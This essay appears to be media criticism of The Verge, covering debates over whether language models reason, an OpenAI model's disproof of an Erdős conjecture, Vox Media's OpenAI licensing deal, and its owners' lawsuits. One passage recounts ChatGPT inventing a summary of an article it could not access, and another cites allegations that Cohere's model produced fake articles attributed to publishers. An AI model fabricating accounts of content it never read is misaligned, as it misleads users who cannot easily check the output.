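Riley relied on a 2024 commentary in Nature by Evelina Fedorenko and two colleagues, who argued that language is mainly a tool for communication. Brain scans show that people use different brain networks for language and for solving mathematical problems, and people who lose their language after brain damage can often still reason. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, learn from enormous amounts of text. Riley concluded that they imitate communication without thinking, and that more data and computing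 power won't change this, Landymore reported in Futurism (*Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*).

The neuroscience doesn't establish his conclusion. It suggests that people can think without language, but a machine might still be able to learn to reason from text. rollofthedice2, in *The Larger Language Mistake*, pointed out that Fedorenko and her colleagues described language as reflecting the sophistication of human thought. If so, text contains a great deal of information about how people reason, even if language and reasoning use separate parts of the brain, and a model might learn from it.

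Riley replied that people also have knowledge they can't easily put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. This is a reasonable argument that text leaves out some knowledge, but it doesn't show that text leaves out reasoning. He also narrowed his position to the claim that more text wouldn't produce "omniscient robots", which is much easier to defend than the claim that language models can't think.

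His essay also predicted that a language model could remix human knowledge but would remain "a dead-metaphor machine", while people stayed at the forefront of discovery. He argued that scientific revolutions happen when people become dissatisfied with existing ideas, and that a language model has no reason to become dissatisfied with its data.

### The Erdős result

Six months later, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had found a grid that gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and he conjectured that the same was true of every arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had constructed arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed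 number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ could be 0.014.

Erdős's grid can be understood through the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce more pairs at the right distance. Number theorists already knew the methods but hadn't expected them to help with this problem. OpenAI said the model was built for general reasoning and had no special training for mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

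This refutes Riley's prediction that a language model could only ever be a "common-sense repository". Most mathematicians who had thought about the problem believed Erdős was right, so the model didn't get its answer by repeating the usual view. The answer also makes it hard to claim that such systems can't reason, unless reasoning means more than working through a long, original argument correctly.

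A weaker form of Riley's point about remixing still holds. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* said that the model used ideas mathematicians had already explored, but pursued the possibility that Erdős was wrong until it found a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, said AI can keep working in difficult territory for longer than people can without getting overwhelmed. Human mathematicians also combine existing ideas, so calling the result a remix doesn't make it less of a discovery.

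The result doesn't test whether AI can start a scientific revolution, because Erdős chose the question and the proof answered it within existing mathematics. It also doesn't settle whether the model has thoughts the way people do. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, had already criticised the assumption that a machine that behaves like a mind must have one. No benchmark or proof could decide whether it does, so nobody can use that question to predict what AI will be able to do.

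Riley hadn't changed his view much in an interview published in June. He told Baránek (2026), in *We Need the Friction of Existence*, that AI might eventually let people do more with computers than they could alone. But he still described its output as "an average of human thought", which is a poor description of a proof that no human had found in nearly 80 years.

### What people can check

Patel's own argument about AI's limits is about whether its work can be checked. In September 2026 he said he had written the software brain essay when he did because the hype ignored "the lack of verifiability in every domain except software". He added, "That's getting a little blurry now," in remarks excerpted by Roush. The essay comes closest to this argument in its passage on law.

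A legal strategy or a summary of an unfamiliar article is much harder to check than code, which a programmer can run to see whether it passes its tests. In May 2024, Willison recorded, Patel gave ChatGPT a link to one of his own articles. The Verge's site blocked ChatGPT from reading the article, and ChatGPT invented a summary. Patel could tell at once because he had written the article, but most people would have had to read it first.

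Mathematics was always an exception to Patel's rule, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line, as they did for the Erdős result. His rule was therefore too broad, but the proof fits his underlying argument that AI does best where people can tell whether an answer is right.

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test for him. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent. People have to judge much of this work, so AI has clearly improved at more than the tasks a computer can grade.

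Three days before Anthropic published that score, Patel had said on The Vergecast that "agents aren't real". If he meant that they can't do useful work, he was wrong, because Johnson had already watched one order her dinner. But Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional standard on nearly three-fifths of the projects, and a client who doesn't know which ones failed must check them all. Checking can take much of the time the agent was supposed to save, especially when the client lacks the skill to do the work.

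## How does it cover AI law when its owners have money at stake?

The Verge reports on court cases that could make its owners richer or poorer. Vox Media licensed The Verge's articles to OpenAI in 2024, then sued Cohere and Google. The site's buyer, Penske Media, had already brought cases against Google.

### The OpenAI deal

On 29 May 2024 Vox Media announced a content licensing deal with OpenAI. Such deals let an AI company use a publisher's articles in return for money or services. OpenAI could train its models on Vox Media's archives, according to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024). It could also use current articles to answer questions in ChatGPT, with citations and links to them. The deal covered The Verge, Vox, New York magazine, Eater, SB Nation and other sites.

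In return, Vox Media got money, the use of OpenAI's technology and any readers ChatGPT sent to its sites. OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024) named two products the technology would improve. One was Gift Scout, a shopping search tool at The Strategist, New York magazine's product recommendation site. The other was Forte, the data platform Vox Media used to target ads.

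Neither company published the contract or the price, and they described its length only as "multi-year". The Verge reported that a Vox Media spokesperson, Lauren Starke, declined to share the terms when its own reporter asked. The same story gave estimates for two other publishers: $250 million over five years for News Corp, and $5 million to $10 million for the Financial Times. Those estimates are too far apart to be much help in guessing what Vox Media got.

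Staff learned of the deal the day it was announced. The Vox Media Union, which represents The Verge's journalists, said that the company had informed its members "without warning" and that the partnership could harm them. It also objected to generative AI on ethical and environmental grounds. New York Magazine Union (2024) said it had proposed standards for the use of AI in March, during contract talks with Vox Media, and had received only "excuses and delays" after more than two months of asking for a response.

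Pam Wasserstein, then Vox Media's president, defended the deal in a staff memo that VentureBeat (2024) published. She argued that it paid Vox Media for the use of its work and set a precedent for the industry. OpenAI had to credit the company's brands and link to their sites, and the contract limited how much of an article ChatGPT could summarise. Wasserstein also wrote that anyone who scraped the sites to train AI without permission was breaking copyright law, a position Vox Media took to court nine months later.

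The unions had a stronger case about secrecy than about jobs. Axios (2024) pointed out a few days later that most such deals were licensing agreements that didn't change a newsroom's structure or staffing. But Wasserstein's memo didn't give the deal's price or length, and she didn't say whether the people who wrote the articles would get a share.

It is not publicly known whether the contract still covers The Verge. Penske Media Corporation did not mention OpenAI when it announced the purchase. The sale also separated the two products that OpenAI's technology was meant to improve, with Forte going to Penske and The Strategist going to James Murdoch's firm along with New York magazine. The companies may have divided the contract, transferred it to one buyer or let it end. Even if it has ended, OpenAI has probably already trained on The Verge's archive, and it can't easily remove articles from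 a finished model.

### Google Zero

"Google Zero" is Nilay Patel's name for the point at which Google search sends websites almost no visitors. Publishers have long let Google copy their pages for free because search sent them readers who saw advertisements, bought things through links or subscribed. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's results, can answer a question there, so fewer people click through. Publishers lose the income that pays for their reporting, and in time Google has less reporting to summarise.

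Publishers could in theory keep their articles out of AI Overviews, but Penske said in its lawsuit that it couldn't do this and still appear normally in search results, and that losing its place in search would be "devastating". If that is right, a publisher has to choose between losing some of its search visitors to the summaries and losing nearly all of them at once.

It is harder to establish how much traffic AI has already taken. Penske said search traffic to its articles with affiliate links, which earn a commission when readers buy something, had "dropped dramatically". By the end of 2024, its revenue from those visits had fallen by more than a third from its peak, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because ‘no formal bargain’ struck with Google*. These are a plaintiff's figures, and shopping articles can lose readers for other reasons, such as a change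 in how Google ranks them.

The Verge is preparing as if Patel is right. Over two years it has replaced generalist staff with specialists, according to Digiday's *The Verge switches up its audience team to prepare for Google Zero* (2026). One works on newsletters, two work on platforms and community, and an analyst studies what anonymous, registered and paying readers choose to read. The reorganisation is good evidence that The Verge's managers believe the forecast. But their site depends on visitors, so they have as much reason as Penske to blame Google.

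### The owners' lawsuits

Penske sued Google over AI Overviews in 2025 under the Sherman Act, the main US competition law. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the case on 30 September 2026. He found that Penske couldn't prove its claim because publishers and Google had never struck a "formal bargain". In his view, publishers had voluntarily accepted a price of zero for letting Google crawl their sites. He wrote that Penske had only an expectation of traffic, and that "an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*).

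Mehta said he was not unsympathetic to publishers, but he rejected Penske's legal theory. He didn't decide whether AI Overviews had taken readers from Penske, which is the factual claim behind Google Zero, because at that stage a judge asks only whether the alleged facts would break the law if they were true. Vox Media had done better with OpenAI, which agreed by contract to pay and to keep its summaries short.

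In February 2025, Vox Media and 13 other publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, for copyright infringement. They gave the court 75 examples of alleged infringement and said 50 of them included word-for-word copying. In one, Cohere's model allegedly reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article with minor changes. The publishers also said the model generated fake articles and attributed them to the publishers. Tobitt (2025) reports in *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere* that Judge Colleen McMahon fully denied Cohere's motion to dismiss most of the complaint.

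The case is now close to a decision or a trial. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to give Cohere their policies on using AI in their newsrooms, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*. Motions for summary judgment, which ask the judge to decide without a trial, are due on 18 December 2026, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

The OpenAI deal helps Vox Media in this case. Cohere can avoid liability if its copying was fair use, which needs no permission. To decide that, US courts consider, among other things, whether the copying harms the market for the original work. The law firm BakerHostetler noted that the publishers described their licences with OpenAI and other AI companies to show that a market for licensing articles exists. The more AI companies pay for articles, the harder it is for Cohere to argue that its unpaid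 copying doesn't cost publishers money.

Penske and Vox Media also sued Google over advertising technology, on 12 and 14 January 2026. These suits concern the software and auctions that sell space on web pages, not AI, but they matter to The Verge because digital advertising brought in well over half of Vox Media's revenue, according to the company. Vox Media relies on an April 2025 ruling in which Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had deliberately built illegal monopolies in this business, according to PPC Land (2026). Google is appealing. Each publisher must also prove what it lost, which a lawyer quoted in Digiday's *A running list of publisher lawsuits targeting Google’s ad tech practices* expected to be the harder part.

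Both advertising suits appear to be pending. Two buyers have split Vox Media's sites, so it is unclear who would collect the money if Vox Media won this suit or the one against Cohere.

### Musk v. Altman

The biggest legal story of 2026 for The Verge's policy and AI reporters was a case in which neither of the site's owners was a party. Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million when it was a non-profit. He later sued, claiming that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves by abandoning its mission. He wanted OpenAI returned to non-profit control and asked for $134 billion in damages (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). The trial began in Oakland in late April, and the jury rejected his claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

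The Verge kept a running list of the exhibits as they became public, summarizing each one and marking the most important with an asterisk. The list was probably its most distinctive contribution, because every reporter in the courtroom heard the same witnesses, but few readers would go through the exhibits themselves. The list also let readers check The Verge's account against documents, which they can't do with a scoop from unnamed sources.

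Other writers relied on The Verge's daily reports. Legum linked to it for Musk's testimony, and Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, used its account of a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board.

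Murati gave this important safety information under oath. Her testimony also covers her doubts about Altman, which The Verge had left out of its reporting on his firing. But Musk's case was about a charity's money and structure, and safety came up largely as evidence of whether Altman was honest. The testimony is therefore more informative about how OpenAI's managers treated their own rules than about how dangerous the model was.

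### Reporting on its own parent

When Vox Media sued Google over advertising in January 2026, a policy reporter at The Verge covered the lawsuit. The story identified Vox Media as "The Verge's parent company" and called it the latest in a wave of publishers to sue. It also quoted the company's self-flattering claim that it could have produced more "high-quality, premium journalism" without Google's conduct.

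The wording was mostly careful, and one sentence about Google could have come from a reporter with no connection to the case. In it, The Verge referred to Google's "illegal ad tech monopoly" as a fact, as a court had found, but wrote that Google had "allegedly" profited at publishers' expense, which Vox Media still had to prove.

### What the ethics policy covers

The Verge's *Ethics Statement*, in the version online in April 2025, bars its journalists from accepting gifts, meals or travel from companies they cover, investing in those companies, or letting them see a story before publication. The Verge also promises to remind readers of its ties to Vox Media's major investors when it writes directly about those investors' business.

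That promise didn't cover OpenAI, which was a customer of Vox Media, not one of the named investors. Verge reporters couldn't let OpenAI buy them lunch, but the statement had no rule about AI licensing deals, under which OpenAI could pay to use everything they had written. Vox Media's company-wide guidelines also applied to The Verge and may have gone further.

By December 2025, The Verge appears to have removed the investors' names and added a rule that outside contributors must disclose any potential conflict of interest in every story. It did not add a matching rule for its parent company's contracts.

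The Verge has been open about the most obvious conflicts. Emilia David's report on the OpenAI deal called Vox Media "The Verge's parent company", in a passage quoted by OSnews, and the story on the Google suit did the same. But those stories were about Vox Media, so leaving out the connection would have been very strange. An ordinary story about a new OpenAI model or someone else's copyright case is a better test. The published rules let editors decide whether to disclose the connection in such stories, so a missing disclosure doesn't mean that there is no financial tie.

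### Would bias show?

Critics expected the deal to damage trust whatever the reporters did. Aftermath's *Media Companies Like Vox Are Feeding Their Journalists’ Work Into An AI* argued that readers could no longer rely on The Verge to cover AI critically, and would imagine Altman behind its reporters "with a big novelty cheque". It accepted that people at The Verge did great work, but objected to the appearance of a conflict, which good stories can't remove.

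The stories since then don't look bought. Hayden Field's Pentagon story was harsh on OpenAI, and Kylie Robison's report on Orion angered Altman. Tom Warren's accurate forecasts of release dates gave OpenAI's models some free publicity but didn't praise them. Allison Johnson was impressed by Google's Gemini while Vox Media was suing Google.

A few examples like these can't establish that The Verge is independent. Other outlets are more likely to pick up its harshest stories, so those are the easiest to find. If the owners pressured the newsroom, editors might soften a headline or not assign a story, and readers would never know. Criticism of OpenAI may even help The Verge make money, since it sells subscriptions to people who want such criticism.

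A proper test would have people rate all of The Verge's stories about OpenAI from before and after May 2024, without knowing the dates, and compare them with coverage at an outlet that had no deal. A suitable outlet would be hard to find, because by then the Associated Press, the Financial Times and the publisher of Politico and Business Insider had all signed with OpenAI, and The New York Times was suing it.

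The owners' interests also conflict. OpenAI pays them, so they have a reason to want it to do well and renew the contract. But they are also suing Google and Cohere, which gives them a reason to want the public and the courts to distrust AI companies. If the owners interfered, they would want gentle coverage of OpenAI and tough coverage of Google, roughly the opposite of what Field and Johnson wrote. Neither the deal nor the lawsuits give the owners an obvious stake in rules on safety testing, or in whether Congress overrides state AI laws, except where those laws deal with copyright.

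Publishers that want to sell licences to AI companies and publishers that are suing them both gain if courts decide that AI companies must pay for articles. So do journalists whose salaries depend on the money. If The Verge's coverage of AI law has a slant, it is most likely to be in stories about copyright. Such a slant would be hard to spot by reading other news sites, because most of their publishers want the same ruling.
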